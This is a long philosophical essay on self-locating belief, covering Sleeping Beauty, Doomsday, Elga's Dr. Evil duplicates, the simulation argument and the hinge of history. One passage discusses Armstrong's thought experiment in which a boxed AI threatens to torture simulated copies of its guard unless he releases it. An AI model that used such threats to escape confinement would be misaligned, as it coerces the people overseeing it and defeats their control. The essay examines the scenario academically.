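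Neal concluded that if the reference class always cancels out of a rule, the rule should not mention one. Under his proposal, full non-indexical conditioning, you condition on everything you remember, however trivial, but only in the form "someone with these memories exists", without adding that this person is you. Beauty's two wakings would never be exactly alike, since a fly might crawl up the wall on one day and down it on the other. If any given waking has a tiny chance ε of matching her present experience in every detail, the chance that some waking matches it is ε on heads and almost exactly 2ε on tails. The probability of heads is therefore 1/3, and deriving it requires no reference class or principle about who "I" might have been.

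### A million copies

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a machine will make a million exact copies of you while you sleep tonight, and that otherwise it will do nothing. You and any copies will wake in identical rooms. When you wake in one of these rooms, how confident should you be that the copies exist?

A thirder puts the odds in favour of copies at 0.001 × 1,000,001 to 0.999 × 1, or about 1,001 to 1, which gives a credence of 99.9%. A halfer leaves the credence at 0.1%, because someone in your situation exists either way. The remaining rules can give almost any credence in between.

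| Rule | Credence that the copies exist |
|---|---|
| Thirding | 99.9% |
| Halfing | 0.1% |
| Self-sampling among you, any copies and 999 other people | 50% |
| Self-sampling among all humans so far and any copies | 99.9% |
| Full non-indexical conditioning, copies with small random differences | 99.9% |
| Full non-indexical conditioning, copies exactly alike | 0.1% |

The last two rows differ because Neal's rule weighs each hypothesis by how probable it makes it that someone has your exact memories. If each person who wakes notices slightly different things, a million copies give a million more chances for someone to have those memories. If they all have exactly the same experience, the original already guarantees that someone has it, so the copies don't change the probability. Neal's defence of the rule assumes a universe too small for exact duplicates to be likely, so it does not cover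 this example, which stipulates them.

Thirders defend the 99.9% by counting people. If the machine ran for 1,000 people, it would on average copy one of them, and about a million people would then wake in a room as copies or as their original, against 999 who woke uncopied. Nothing about your room suggests that you are among the 999. Halfers reply that this confuses the share of people with the share of runs. Zhang compares a game that pays $1 for heads and $2 for tails. A third of the winnings come from heads, but nobody would conclude that heads has a probability of 1/3. Likewise, the machine makes copies in one run out of 1,000, so halfers put the probability that it made copies in your run at 1/1,000. Bostrom keeps the prior odds for a single run but agrees with the thirders if there really are a great many runs, because most of the people in your situation are then actual copies, not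 merely possible ones.

Thirders and halfers count differently because they disagree about whether you could have failed to be there. In the lottery, Ann was one of ten million existing people, and most losers never reached a room, so reaching one was evidence. Thirders treat copies the same way, as if a world with more copies gave you more chances to exist. Halfers deny that there was a pool of people waiting to become copies. Neal thinks this denial tacitly assumes that each person has a private essence that extra copies cannot share. Without such essences, he argues, more copies mean more chances for a person like you to exist.

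A thirder about Beauty can still be a halfer about the machine. Beauty exists on Tuesday whichever way the coin lands, but on heads she sleeps through it, so when she is awake she can rule out that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. If the machine makes no copies, there is no sleeping copy that you can rule out being. Schwarz draws this distinction for a traveller whom a teleporter may recreate on one moon or on two, and thinks that the traveller's evidence arguably supports a credence of 1/2 in each outcome. Bostrom reports that Kierland and Monton also distinguish duplicating people from waking one person repeatedly. But Elga's reasoning carries over to the machine if you accept that someone who knows she is the original should have credence 1 in 1,000 that there are copies. Lewis's kind of halfer has to reject that, because on learning that she is the original, her credence in copies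 would fall to about one in a billion, even if it was not yet settled whether the machine would make them.

### Doom, freak observers and the reference class

Self-sampling leads to the notorious Doomsday Argument, which John Leslie defended and credited to the physicist Brandon Carter. Suppose you are roughly the 60 billionth human, and you think it equally likely that there will be 10¹¹ humans in all or, if humanity colonises the galaxy, 10¹⁴. If you are a random draw from all humans, your chance of having exactly your birth rank is 1/10¹¹ on the short history and 1/10¹⁴ on the long one. Your credence in the long history should therefore fall from 50% to about 0.1%, before you consider any evidence about specific risks such as asteroids or weapons.

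Neal thinks the conclusion is absurd, chiefly because it depends on who counts as human. Including extinct relatives or great apes, or excluding descendants with computers in their brains, would change it. Evidence that another 10¹¹ people had lived in prehistoric China could double the odds that we colonise the galaxy. By the same logic, a villager who knows that about 100 people live in her village, and that it is the highest settlement in the world, could conclude that the world's population is probably small. Bostrom has compared choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, which many people are content to leave open. Neal answers that deciding whom to call human, unlike choosing a prior, doesn't express any belief about the world.

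*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) concludes that the choice of reference class makes no substantive difference if the class is large enough for the question. This fits the Sleeping Beauty problem, where the answer settles near 1/3 as the class grows. It helps less with the Doomsday argument, where the dispute is over which large class to use.

Thirding avoids the doomsday argument's conclusion. Weighting the long history by its 1,000 times larger population exactly cancels the 1,000 times lower chance of having such an early birth rank in it. Neal's rule gives the same result without the weighting, because the chance that somebody with your memories is born 60 billionth does not depend on how many people are born later.

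Halfing also avoids this problem if you know your birth rank, but it works poorly in a very large universe. Instruments sometimes fail and people sometimes cheat, so with enough observers, someone will have seen any given misleading result. Bostrom calls these people freak observers. A halfer keeps the prior odds between all worlds that contain someone with her evidence, so if every world she considers is large enough to contain such a person, nothing she sees can favour one world over another. Self-sampling from a wider class solves this, because only a small share of observers are misled. Full non-indexical conditioning has the same weakness as halfing once exact duplicates of you are almost certain to exist. Neal estimates that this would require a universe about 10 to the power of 30 billion times larger than the part we can observe. An infinite universe would be large enough, but he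 treats that case separately and with caution.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to thirding is a thought experiment set in 2100, when physicists have narrowed the options to two equally well-supported theories. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers under one theory and a trillion times as many under the other. Before the physicists run a simple experiment to decide between the theories, a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. The objection applies to thirding if the number of people with exactly your evidence grows in proportion to the number of observers. If one of the theories makes the universe infinite, a thirder should be certain of that theory before any measurement.

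The rule favors a theory for making a person with your memories more likely to exist, not for implying more intelligent beings. Neal considers the theory that all bacteria are intelligent, which would multiply the number of intelligent beings on Earth by about 10²¹. The rule doesn't raise this theory's probability, because you are not a bacterium and the theory makes a person with your memories no more likely.

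Neal's replies depend on how the theories differ. If they agree about the size of the universe but disagree about how densely observers fill it, he thinks the philosopher may be right. His example is L. S. Marochnik's theory that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy. Suppose the zone is a tenth of the galaxy and the theory starts at even odds with the view that such planets form everywhere. A thirder lowers the odds to 1 to 10, since the theory allows fewer planets on which you could have been born. If astronomers then find that the Sun lies in the zone, the odds return to even. Someone who reasons as if they were randomly sampled from all intelligent observers stays at even odds until the astronomers' finding, then moves to 10 to 1 in the theory's favour. Neal compares the finding to catching a fish in the only lake you have checked, which is acidic. The catch is no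 evidence about whether the species lives only in acidic lakes.

To test this, he imagines beings who live in the atmosphere of every star, whichever theory is true. Their odds go to 1 to 10 when they learn that the Sun has an inhabited planet, and back to even when they learn that it lies in the zone, matching the thirder's. Self-samplers can agree with them only by putting both kinds of being in one class, and their verdict then depends on how many star-beings there are, which seems irrelevant to where planets form.

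In practice there is also a limit on how far the rule favours crowded universes, because intelligent species can interfere with one another. If p is the chance that someone like you arises when nobody interferes, and kp is the expected number of species that would prevent it or make themselves known, the chance that you exist with your memories is

p × e^(−kp)

This rises with p only until p = 1/k, where you should expect about one such species. Beyond that point, a theory with more life makes your existence less likely. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* still finds that Neal's method gives inappropriate answers about life elsewhere, close to those of the presumptuous philosopher.

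Neal offers much less support for thirding when the theories disagree about the size of the universe. He grants that a trillion-to-one preference for the larger universe strikes most people as unreasonable, and that no imagined companion supports it. He replies that nobody has a sound basis for the prior odds between such theories, so nobody can be sure the final odds are wrong. He adds that supporters of the smaller universe could remove its disadvantage by adding a trillion similar universes to their theory. A thirder cannot make either reply about the copying machine, because its chance of 1 in 1,000 is part of the setup, so she has to defend the jump to 99.9% itself.

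## Whether to divide credence equally among duplicates

Thirders and halfers disagree about how much credence a world should get for containing several copies of you, but both usually divide the world's credence equally among the copies. Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) is the best-known defence of equal division.

Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, and Dup is now reading the same message. If Dup goes through the motions of surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.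 Should he surrender?

Dr. Evil might reason that he cannot tell whether he is Dr. Evil or the duplicate, and that his plans are not worth the risk of torture. Before the message came, he might instead have reasoned that he was certainly Dr. Evil, that nobody could reach him, and that he did not care what happened to duplicates. Elga defends the first argument.

### When surrender is the better choice

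Suppose Dr. Evil values destroying the Earth at 10, being tortured at −100, and surrendering at 0, whoever he is. Let d be his credence that he is Dup. Refusing to surrender is then worth

10 × (1 − d) − 100 × d

If d is 1/2, refusing is worth −45, so he should surrender. The two options are equally good at d = 1/11, or about 9%, and below that he should refuse. With other payoffs, a credence of 1/2 favours surrender whenever torture would be worse for him than success would be good.

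This calculation counts only what his own act causes. If he is Dup, refusing has no effect on the Earth, but it is excellent evidence that the real Dr. Evil is refusing too. A Dr. Evil who follows EDT and wants the Earth destroyed even if he is Dup would value refusing at 10 − 100 × d, which raises the threshold only from 1/11 to 1/10.

He may also doubt that the duplicate exists. In *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, Rees gives him a credence of 1/2 that the Force has a working duplicate and 1/4 that he is it. That is the halfer's answer, and a thirder would say 1/3. He should surrender on either figure. A halfer would refuse only if the chance of a duplicate were below 2/11 (about 18%), and a thirder only if it were below 1/10. Elga's principle is compatible with both views because it covers only how to divide credence within a world.

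Rees argues that Dr. Evil, unlike Sleeping Beauty, can safely use his credences as betting odds. If the coin lands tails, Beauty makes the same bet twice and collects or pays twice. Dr. Evil is either the original or the duplicate, never both, so he has only one outcome to consider.

### Elga's argument

Elga begins with a simpler case, which he takes from Robert Stalnaker. O'Leary is locked in the trunk of his car overnight. He will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and by the second waking he will have forgotten the first, like a Sleeping Beauty who knows that the coin landed tails. He therefore can't use the lack of an earlier memory to work out which waking this is. Similarly, Dr. Evil can trust his memories as a record of Dr. Evil's past, but he would have the same memories if he were the duplicate, so they aren't evidence that the past was his own.

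Elga compares centred worlds, which are the positions (a particular person at a particular time) that an agent might occupy in a possible world. He calls two centred worlds similar if they belong to the same possible world and the two people's experiences and apparent memories are indistinguishable. His indifference principle is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. He rejects the stronger claim that all indistinguishable situations deserve equal credence, which would make you as confident that you are a brain in a vat as that you are not.

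Suppose researchers duplicate a man named Al while he sleeps, and Al and the duplicate wake with indistinguishable experiences. Let a be the credence Al should have, on waking, that he is Al. Elga argues that a is 1/2, as follows.

1. Add a coin toss. While Al sleeps, the researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, then duplicate him whatever the result. The premise is that an irrelevant coin toss should not change a.
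2. On waking, his credence in heads should be 10%. The premise is that he knew the chance beforehand and has learned nothing relevant to the toss.
3. If he learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%. The premise is that the duplication happens in the same way on heads and tails.
4. If he learned instead that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should again be 10%. Elga recognises that this premise is controversial.

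The second and third steps make the coin independent of who he is, which gives these credences:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| He is Al | 0.1 × a | 0.9 × a |
| He is the duplicate | 0.1 × (1 − a) | 0.9 × (1 − a) |

The information in step 4 leaves only the top-left and bottom-right cells. Heads then has a probability of 10% only if

0.1 × a / [0.1 × a + 0.9 × (1 − a)] = 0.1

and the only solution is a = 1/2.

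Elga supports step 4 with a third case. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but they let only one person wake. On heads they wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma, and on tails they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows exactly what step 4 describes. Elga argues that this person's credence in heads should still be 10%, because someone was going to wake with these experiences whichever way the coin landed.

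One could object that the person who wakes should trust his memory of being Al. But he would then conclude that he had escaped the coma and that the coin had landed heads. The duplicate would draw the same conclusion if the coin landed tails, which is nine times as likely. Al could foresee before going to sleep that whoever woke would be confident of heads.

### The charge of circularity

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) argue in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* that the coma step assumes what Elga wants to prove. They let Al start with any credence a that he is Al, and then condition on his being the one who woke. If a is 0.9, his credence in heads rises from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if a was 1/2. In their view, Al has lost information, because he no longer knows who he is, but has also learned that his identity matches the coin. If he thinks he is probably Al, he should therefore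 become more confident of heads.

Azhar and colleagues still consider equal credence a reasonable default, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture enough. They object to Elga presenting the principle as something he has derived. Elga replied by email that the argument is not circular if step 4 is an undefended premise that is independently appealing. They accept this, but they don't find the premise independently appealing.

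Their calculation does not show by itself that the argument is circular. In any valid argument, someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The argument is circular only if equal division is the only reason to accept the 10%, and there seems to be another. Suppose a nurse who knows the whole plan sees one of the two men wake but can't tell which one he is. Her credence in heads should be 10%, since one of them was going to wake on either result. The man can tell her everything he remembers, but she already knew that he would have Al's memories. If his credence is 50%, he disagrees with her without any evidence he can point to. In 1,000 runs of the experiment, the coin would have landed heads for about 100 of the people who woke.

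A critic can accept the 10% in the coma case but deny that it bears on plain duplication, for a reason given in Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024). In ordinary uncertainty, some physical process settles the outcome, and our credences should reflect how that process works. In the coma case, the coin settles who wakes. When both men wake, however, no process puts "you" into one body instead of the other. Adlam concludes that no division of credence between them is rationally required, and that analogies with ordinary cases give no reason to require one.

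Elga connects the cases by delaying the coma. Both men wake, and five minutes later the researchers put one of them into a coma, depending on how the coin landed. Anyone still awake after that has the information in step 4. With no delay, this is the original coma case, and it is hard to see why the length of the delay should matter. The nurse's credence in heads is 10% in the delayed case too. A man who began with a = 0.9 and conditions on still being awake ends up at 50%, so he disagrees with her.

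David Builes has argued that if you are more confident of being one duplicate than the other, your twin will be equally confident of being that same duplicate, so the two of you must disagree. Adlam answers that this is a problem only if exactly one credence is rational, which she denies. She would probably accept the disagreement.

She thinks such credences express how much you care about each duplicate. She imagines making five copies of someone and assigning them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. The copies spend a year in comas, are fed in proportion to their numbers, and then bet on which number they have. They should all bet on 1 if they want the largest total winnings, since two of them will win, but on 10 if they care about one another in proportion to body mass.

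For Dr. Evil, d would then be the weight he gives to Dup's welfare. If he cares only about the man on the moon, d is 0, and he can refuse without error. But a selfish man normally cares about himself, whoever he turns out to be. If Dr. Evil found himself in the torture chamber, it would hardly console him that the man on the moon was safe. Adlam's view gives him no guidance about how to weigh the possibility that he is the one facing torture. That is a serious weakness in a theory of what he should do, though it does not show that equal weights are required.

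Sebens and Carroll, in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014), argue for equal division differently. Their principle is that your credence about which of several identical observers you are should not depend on the state of their surroundings. A strengthened version of this principle divides credence equally between Dr. Evil and Dup. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the same principle leads to the usual quantum probabilities, which are often unequal. If they are right, equal division is a good rule for ordinary duplicates, but not for every kind of copy.

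### Weatherson's objections

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Weatherson argues that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same precise probability. Nobody has a similar basis for assigning a precise probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson represents this kind of uncertainty with a set of probability functions, which gives a proposition a range of values instead of a single one. Dr. Evil could treat the two hypotheses about himself alike by giving each a range from 0.2 to 0.8, so the symmetry between them does not require him to give either exactly 1/2.

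Weatherson applies this to the coma case with a story about a horse race. Mack rolls a die to choose which of six horses to back. Jane knows his method but nothing about the horses, so her credence that he rolled a two is 1/6. Then she hears him celebrating a win. Since he won, he rolled a two only if horse two won, and she has no precise credence about that, so her credence about the die becomes imprecise too. Weatherson thinks the same happens to Al's credence in heads when he wakes and learns that the coin matches his identity. On this view, having no reason to raise or lower a credence is not a reason to keep it the same.

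A defender can answer that the horses run their race independently of Mack's die, whereas the coin alone decides whether Al or the duplicate wakes. The nurse knows the chance of heads, so she can work out that the man in front of her has a 10% probability of being Al. She has no separate uncertainty about his identity that could make her credence about the coin imprecise. Weatherson would have to say that the man himself does have such an uncertainty, and the reasons for thinking so come mainly from Weatherson's view of evidence.

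The objection may not change Dr. Evil's decision, since it matters only if his range of credences in being Dup extends below 1/11. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6, refusing is worth between −34 and −56, and he should surrender on every value in the range. If the range is 0 to 1, refusing is worth anything from 10 to −100, and he needs a further rule for choosing with imprecise credences.

Infinitely many duplicates cause a different problem. Suppose Dr. Evil makes one duplicate of Morgan for every whole number, and each has an invisible serial number. Equal division gives each number a probability of zero. Those zeros add up to zero, although Morgan is certain to have some number. So to divide her credence equally, she must give up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. The statistician Bruno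 de Finetti was willing to do so because the rule forbids an even spread over the whole numbers.

Weatherson then adds a second number. Every duplicate is now immortal, and Dr. Evil erases each one's memories every fifty years. Morgan's left leg shows her serial number, L, and her right leg shows the number of erasures so far, R. If she learned that L was 57, only 58 values of R would make L at least as large as R, and infinitely many would not, so the probability that L is at least as large as R would be 0. If she learned instead that R was 68, the same reasoning would make that probability 1. Whatever the two numbers are, learning only L would lead her to a probability of 0, and learning only R would lead her to a probability of 1.

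The problem does not require an actual infinity of duplicates. Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a die and torture him if it lands six. Otherwise he will release him, make two duplicates, and roll again to decide whether to torture both or release both and make two duplicates of each, and so on. Based on the die alone, Odysseus's chance of torture is 1/6. But if the process ends with one, three or seven Odysseuses, the share who are tortured is 1, 2/3 or 4/7. The process ends with probability one, and the share is above one half whenever it ends.

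Weatherson admits that these cases do not refute Elga. A defender can follow de Finetti and reject the inference from "this is probable whatever the total" to "this is probable". The Odysseus case also resembles an older puzzle, the shooting room, which involves strangers instead of duplicates, so the trouble may not come from the indifference principle. Someone who wants to keep countable additivity could limit equal division to finite numbers of duplicates, which still covers the Dr. Evil case. But the limit would look arbitrary, because infinitely many duplicates are just as hard to tell apart as finitely many.

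Weatherson also questions Elga's assumption that two people with indistinguishable experiences have the same evidence. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that your evidence is what you know. On that view, Dr. Evil's evidence might include the fact that he is on the moon, which Dup cannot know. Weatherson grants that this begs the question against Elga, who would reject the view. But he adds that Al may be unsure which theory of evidence is correct, and that this doubt is enough to make Al's credence in heads imprecise.

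Elga can reply that the message undermines whatever knowledge Dr. Evil had of his location. Dr. Evil knew where he was partly because he had no reason to suspect a replica, and now a source he trusts completely has told him of one. A follower of Williamson can still insist that some of the knowledge survives, but must then explain how Dr. Evil could use it, since Dup will claim the same knowledge with the same confidence.

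Two further problems need only small repairs. In the first, Dr. Evil makes 999 duplicates of Dakota and puts the thousand women in rooms whose colours run gradually from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green. Neighbouring rooms look the same, so the principle seems to require Dakota to be as confident that she is in the red room as that she is in the green one she can see. Weatherson suggests counting two situations as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same situations. In the second, a scientist is unsure of the exact half-life of a new element. Every fully specific possibility then has a probability of zero, so the principle as Elga states it does not limit how she divides her credence between two wakings. Weatherson offers a version that compares broader possibilities, such as "this is the first waking", and thinks Elga should accept it.

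### How this differs from ordinary scepticism

Elga thinks Dr. Evil should seriously doubt that he is on the moon, but denies that everyone should therefore doubt that they have a body. The hypothesis that only you exist, as a deluded brain in a vat, conflicts with nearly everything you believe about the world, so you may reasonably give it very little credence even if your experience cannot rule it out. The hypothesis that Dr. Evil is Dup conflicts with none of his beliefs about what the world contains. He already believes that one man is on the moon and another is in the laboratory, and is unsure only which one he is.

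Elga illustrates the difference with a story the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that the program feeding them their experiences is labeled "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that some of the brains are having exactly his experiences, he should wonder whether he is one of them, and if there are many such brains, he should think he probably is. Someone who has never seen such a room has no similar reason to worry.

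Ordinary doubt still matters, because Dr. Evil first has to decide whether to believe the message. If he thought it was probably a forgery, he could dismiss it. Elga also assumes that Dr. Evil knows that people can copy memories but not invent them. Without that assumption, his memories of the Force's honesty might be invented, and he would have to doubt what the world is like as well as his place in it.

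### Threats to simulate the victim

Elga is not entirely comfortable with his conclusion, because it would let Dr. Evil protect himself with duplicates of his own. He could fill his battlestation with brains in vats that have his experiences, and arrange to torture any that surrendered. With the values used earlier, a single brain would be enough to make refusing the better choice. Dr. Evil would then have credence 1/3 in each of three positions. Refusing would be worth (10 − 100)/3, or −30, and surrendering would be worth −100/3, or about −33. The Force could respond by making a second duplicate, Dr. Evil could add more brains, and so on. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) also finds it somewhat unsettling that the principle favours situations with many duplicates of ourselves.

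Stuart Armstrong's thought experiment "The AI in a box boxes you" (2010) replaces the Force with an AI. Dave is guarding an AI that can communicate only through a text terminal. It tells him that unless he releases it, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. The copies will start in the situation he was in five minutes ago and relive everything since, and they will be tortured only if they refuse to release the AI. The AI then asks how certain he is that he is outside the box.

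The threat is evidence that Dave is a copy only if an AI that makes copies is more likely to issue it than an AI that doesn't. An AI that makes no copies can easily bluff, so the threat alone is very weak evidence. Dave should also doubt that an AI could learn enough through a text terminal to copy him perfectly. Suppose his credence that the AI really makes three million copies is one in a million, before he considers how many people would then share his experiences. A halfer's credence in being a copy is also about one in a million, but a thirder's is 75%. The AI could raise the thirder's credence by claiming to make more copies, as long as the thirder's doubts did not grow as fast as the number claimed. Armstrong also suggests a version in which Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. Dave is then in much the same position as Dr. Evil, and both halfers and thirders should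 take the threat seriously.

Dave can't conclude that he is the original just because the AI has only said what it will do if he refuses, so that no copies exist yet. Each copy would later hear the same words and could reason in the same way, and Elga's principle covers people at different times, as it does for O'Leary. But the AI will make copies only if the original Dave refuses, so what Dave should believe depends on what he expects to do. Suppose he is a causal decision theorist who cares only about himself and about keeping the AI confined. If he expects to release it, he should conclude that he is the original, and he should then refuse, because the AI has not threatened to torture the original. If he expects to refuse, and believes the threat, he should conclude that he is almost certainly a copy, and he should then release the AI, because that would spare him the torture without setting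 anything free.

A known policy of ignoring such threats is worth having because it deters them, so it works only against someone who knows about it and acts on that knowledge. Suppose that people lose 100 if they give in and 500 if a threat is carried out against them. If every potential blackmailer would threaten a person known to give in, but only one in fifty would threaten and punish a person known to refuse, the first person loses 100 per blackmailer and the second loses 10 on average. If the blackmailers ignored the policy, threatened everybody and punished everyone who refused, the first person would still lose 100 per blackmailer, but the second would lose 500.

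An AI that could copy Dave perfectly could predict that he would refuse. It would gain nothing from threatening him, and once he had refused, torturing the copies would use computing power without getting the AI out of the box. But Dave's policy of refusing does not remove every reason to make the threat. The AI might misjudge him, enjoy the torture for its own sake, or have committed itself in advance to punishing everyone who refuses, so that later victims take its threats seriously. It might also have made that commitment before Dave adopted his policy, in which case each side is hoping the other will give way.

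If a credible threat reaches Dave anyway, deterrence has already failed. He may have a high credence that he is a copy, and a copy can avoid torture by pressing the release button without harming the world outside. Updating on the threat could then favor giving in, even if refusing was the best policy before the threat arrived.

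## When an unusually important position suggests a simulation

Dr. Evil suspected he was a duplicate because a source he trusted had told him that one existed. In 2003, Bostrom published an argument that gives everyone some reason to suspect something similar, even without such a message.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

A civilisation far more advanced than ours might have enough computing power to simulate the lives of all its ancestors many times over. Bostrom assumes that simulated people would be conscious if the simulation were detailed enough. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that survive to reach that level, f_I the fraction of those that choose to simulate their ancestors, and N the average number of simulations that each of these runs. If a simulation contains about as many people as a real history up to that level, the simulated fraction of all people with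 experiences like ours is

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Suppose that only 1% of civilisations reach the level and only 1% of those run simulations, but that each of these runs a million. The product is then 100, and f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. Bostrom expects N to be so large that f_sim can be well below 1 only if f_P or f_I is almost zero. He concludes that at least one of three claims is true:

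- Almost no civilisations at our stage reach the level needed to run such simulations.
- Almost none of those that reach it run them.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

You need a principle of indifference to get from the third claim to a belief about yourself. Bostrom's principle is that if a fraction x of the people with your kind of experience are simulated, and you have no other evidence about whether you are one of them, your credence that you are should be x. This is stronger than Elga's equal division among duplicates, because it also covers people whose lives and memories differ from yours, as most simulated people's would.

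All our evidence about computing power comes from the world we see, and if that world is simulated, it may tell us little about the computers running it. This objection does not help someone who wants to believe he is real, because if he is, his evidence about computing power is good, and he has to explain why so few civilisations like his go on to run simulations.

The argument does not establish how likely the third claim is. Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* reports that Bostrom put the probability that we are simulated at about 20%. The probability also depends on the rule for self-locating belief. If you start with even odds between a world without simulations and a world with 999 simulated histories for each real one, your credence in being simulated is about 50% if you are a halfer and about 99.8% if you are a thirder.

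### From importance to simulation

Bostrom's formula makes no distinction between kings and peasants, but simulators may have favourite subjects. Someone who seems to be one of them has further evidence, and its strength follows from Bayes' theorem:

odds of being simulated = prior odds × (share of simulated people in such a position / share of real people in such a position)

Bostrom's 20% probability that we are in a simulation is equivalent to odds of 1 to 4. If one real person in a million holds a position of great influence, but one simulated person in a thousand seems to hold one, then seeming to hold one multiplies those odds by 1,000, to 250 to 1. Someone who seems to hold such a position should therefore have a credence of 99.6% that she is simulated.

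The second factor depends on how the simulators work. The economist Robin Hanson imagined a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, built so that one guest from the future could attend. It might contain only the people in the building and a few others visible from it. Such simulations could be full of celebrities. If the simulators reproduce whole planets, however, every simulated Napoleon comes with the ordinary people of his time, so Napoleons are no more common than in reality. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, guesses that most highly accurate simulations would include everyone alive at the time, because it is hard to fake your friends without simulating them, and their friends too. Holding high office would then be no evidence of being simulated, though living in an important era still might be.

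The philosopher William MacAskill applied the inference to periods of history. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he suggested that our descendants would study the most influential time far more than others, just as historians now study the industrial revolution more than fourth-century Indonesia. If you seem to be living at that time, you are therefore more likely to be in a simulation. He added that preventing human extinction matters less in a simulation, because the simulation probably has a short future anyway and the simulators could replace it with another. Evidence that our time is pivotal should therefore raise your credence less in the claim that matters for action, that our time is both pivotal and real.

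MacAskill was reluctant to conclude that he was in a simulation. He thought it more likely that the arguments for the importance of our time were not very good.

### How much evidence importance requires

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) tests the claim that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number. The title comes from Derek Parfit, who wrote that we live during "the hinge of history". MacAskill measures a person's influence by the expected good she can do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it.

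MacAskill sets the prior by self-sampling. If you are a random draw from n people, your chance of being among the m most influential is m/n. With a hundred trillion people still to come, the prior for being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 would take evidence that multiplies the odds by about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance multiplies them by about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. The case for our importance rests on informal arguments that new technologies could soon kill everyone, or that a superhuman AI could permanently lock in the world's values. He does not see how such arguments could be millions of times stronger than a good trial.

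A low prior is not enough to make a claim doubtful. Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a prior of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet you believe it when you see the cards. If they come out in perfect order, though, you suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when an alternative explanation of this kind is not too improbable. For the hinge of history, the alternative is that we are reasoning badly. We notice the events around us more than those of other centuries, and people who want more action on extinction risk have a motive to exaggerate it. In the 2019 post, he supposed that one unimportant century in a hundred would seem pivotal to the people living in it. Seeming pivotal then multiplies the odds that a century is pivotal by at most 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000.

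The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments on the post that the argument depends mostly on its prior, and that the prior is wrong. Some pivotal events, such as human extinction or one set of values taking over for good, can happen only once, so the chance that one happens in a given century should fall as the centuries pass. Ord starts with Laplace's rule, by which an event that has not happened in n periods has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. Homo sapiens has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to measure time in lives instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the coming century is about a twentieth of human history by that measure, which raises the chance to about 5%. A different starting assumption about the hazard rate gives 2.5%.

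MacAskill answered that Ord was assigning a prior to a different claim. "A decisive event will happen this century" does not imply "I am among the most influential people ever", because people alive then may be unable to affect it. He also showed that Laplace's rule gives bad results for superlatives in general. Under the rule, the first person ever to live would have credence 1/2 in being the strongest person of all time, even if she knew billions would follow. If only three people ever lived, their probabilities of being the most influential would add up to only 3/4, although one of them must be.

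Ord agreed that he would not use the rule for strength. He uses it where an early event prevents later ones, or where nobody knows how many people there will be. He then objected that MacAskill's prior almost rules out extinction in the next hundred years. The prior makes it very unlikely that we live in the most influential century, and a century in which humanity dies out has a good chance of being the most influential one. It seems wrong to be so sure that humanity will survive the century before looking at evidence about the risks. I find this a convincing reason not to use MacAskill's prior for the risk of extinction. But it does not show that any particular person can do much about the risk, which is the part of MacAskill's claim that Ord's rule leaves out.

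Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds a related fault. MacAskill's claim includes the assumption that humanity will survive to fill the galaxy. If we knew it was true, there would be no urgency about preventing extinction. Parfit thought our time was decisive precisely because we might not survive it. Mogensen therefore asks what happens if only the expected number of future people is astronomical. Let N now be the number of people who are alive or still to come, in millions. It is tempting to say that the prior for being among the million most influential of them is 1/E(N), where E stands for the expected value. But self-sampling gives 1/n for each possible size n, and averaging over the sizes gives

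Σ (1/n) × P(N = n) = E(1/N)

This can be much larger than 1/E(N), because small values of N dominate the average. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, that possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. MacAskill's figure for a future of a trillion trillion people was 1 in a million trillion, more than ten trillion times smaller.

MacAskill accepts thirding. Thirders also reach Mogensen's figure, E(1/N), if living early has no bearing on influence. A thirder who does not yet know when she lives gives extra weight to large populations, which makes her prior exactly 1/E(N). Learning that she lives early cancels the extra weight, as it does in the Doomsday Argument, and leaves her with E(1/N).

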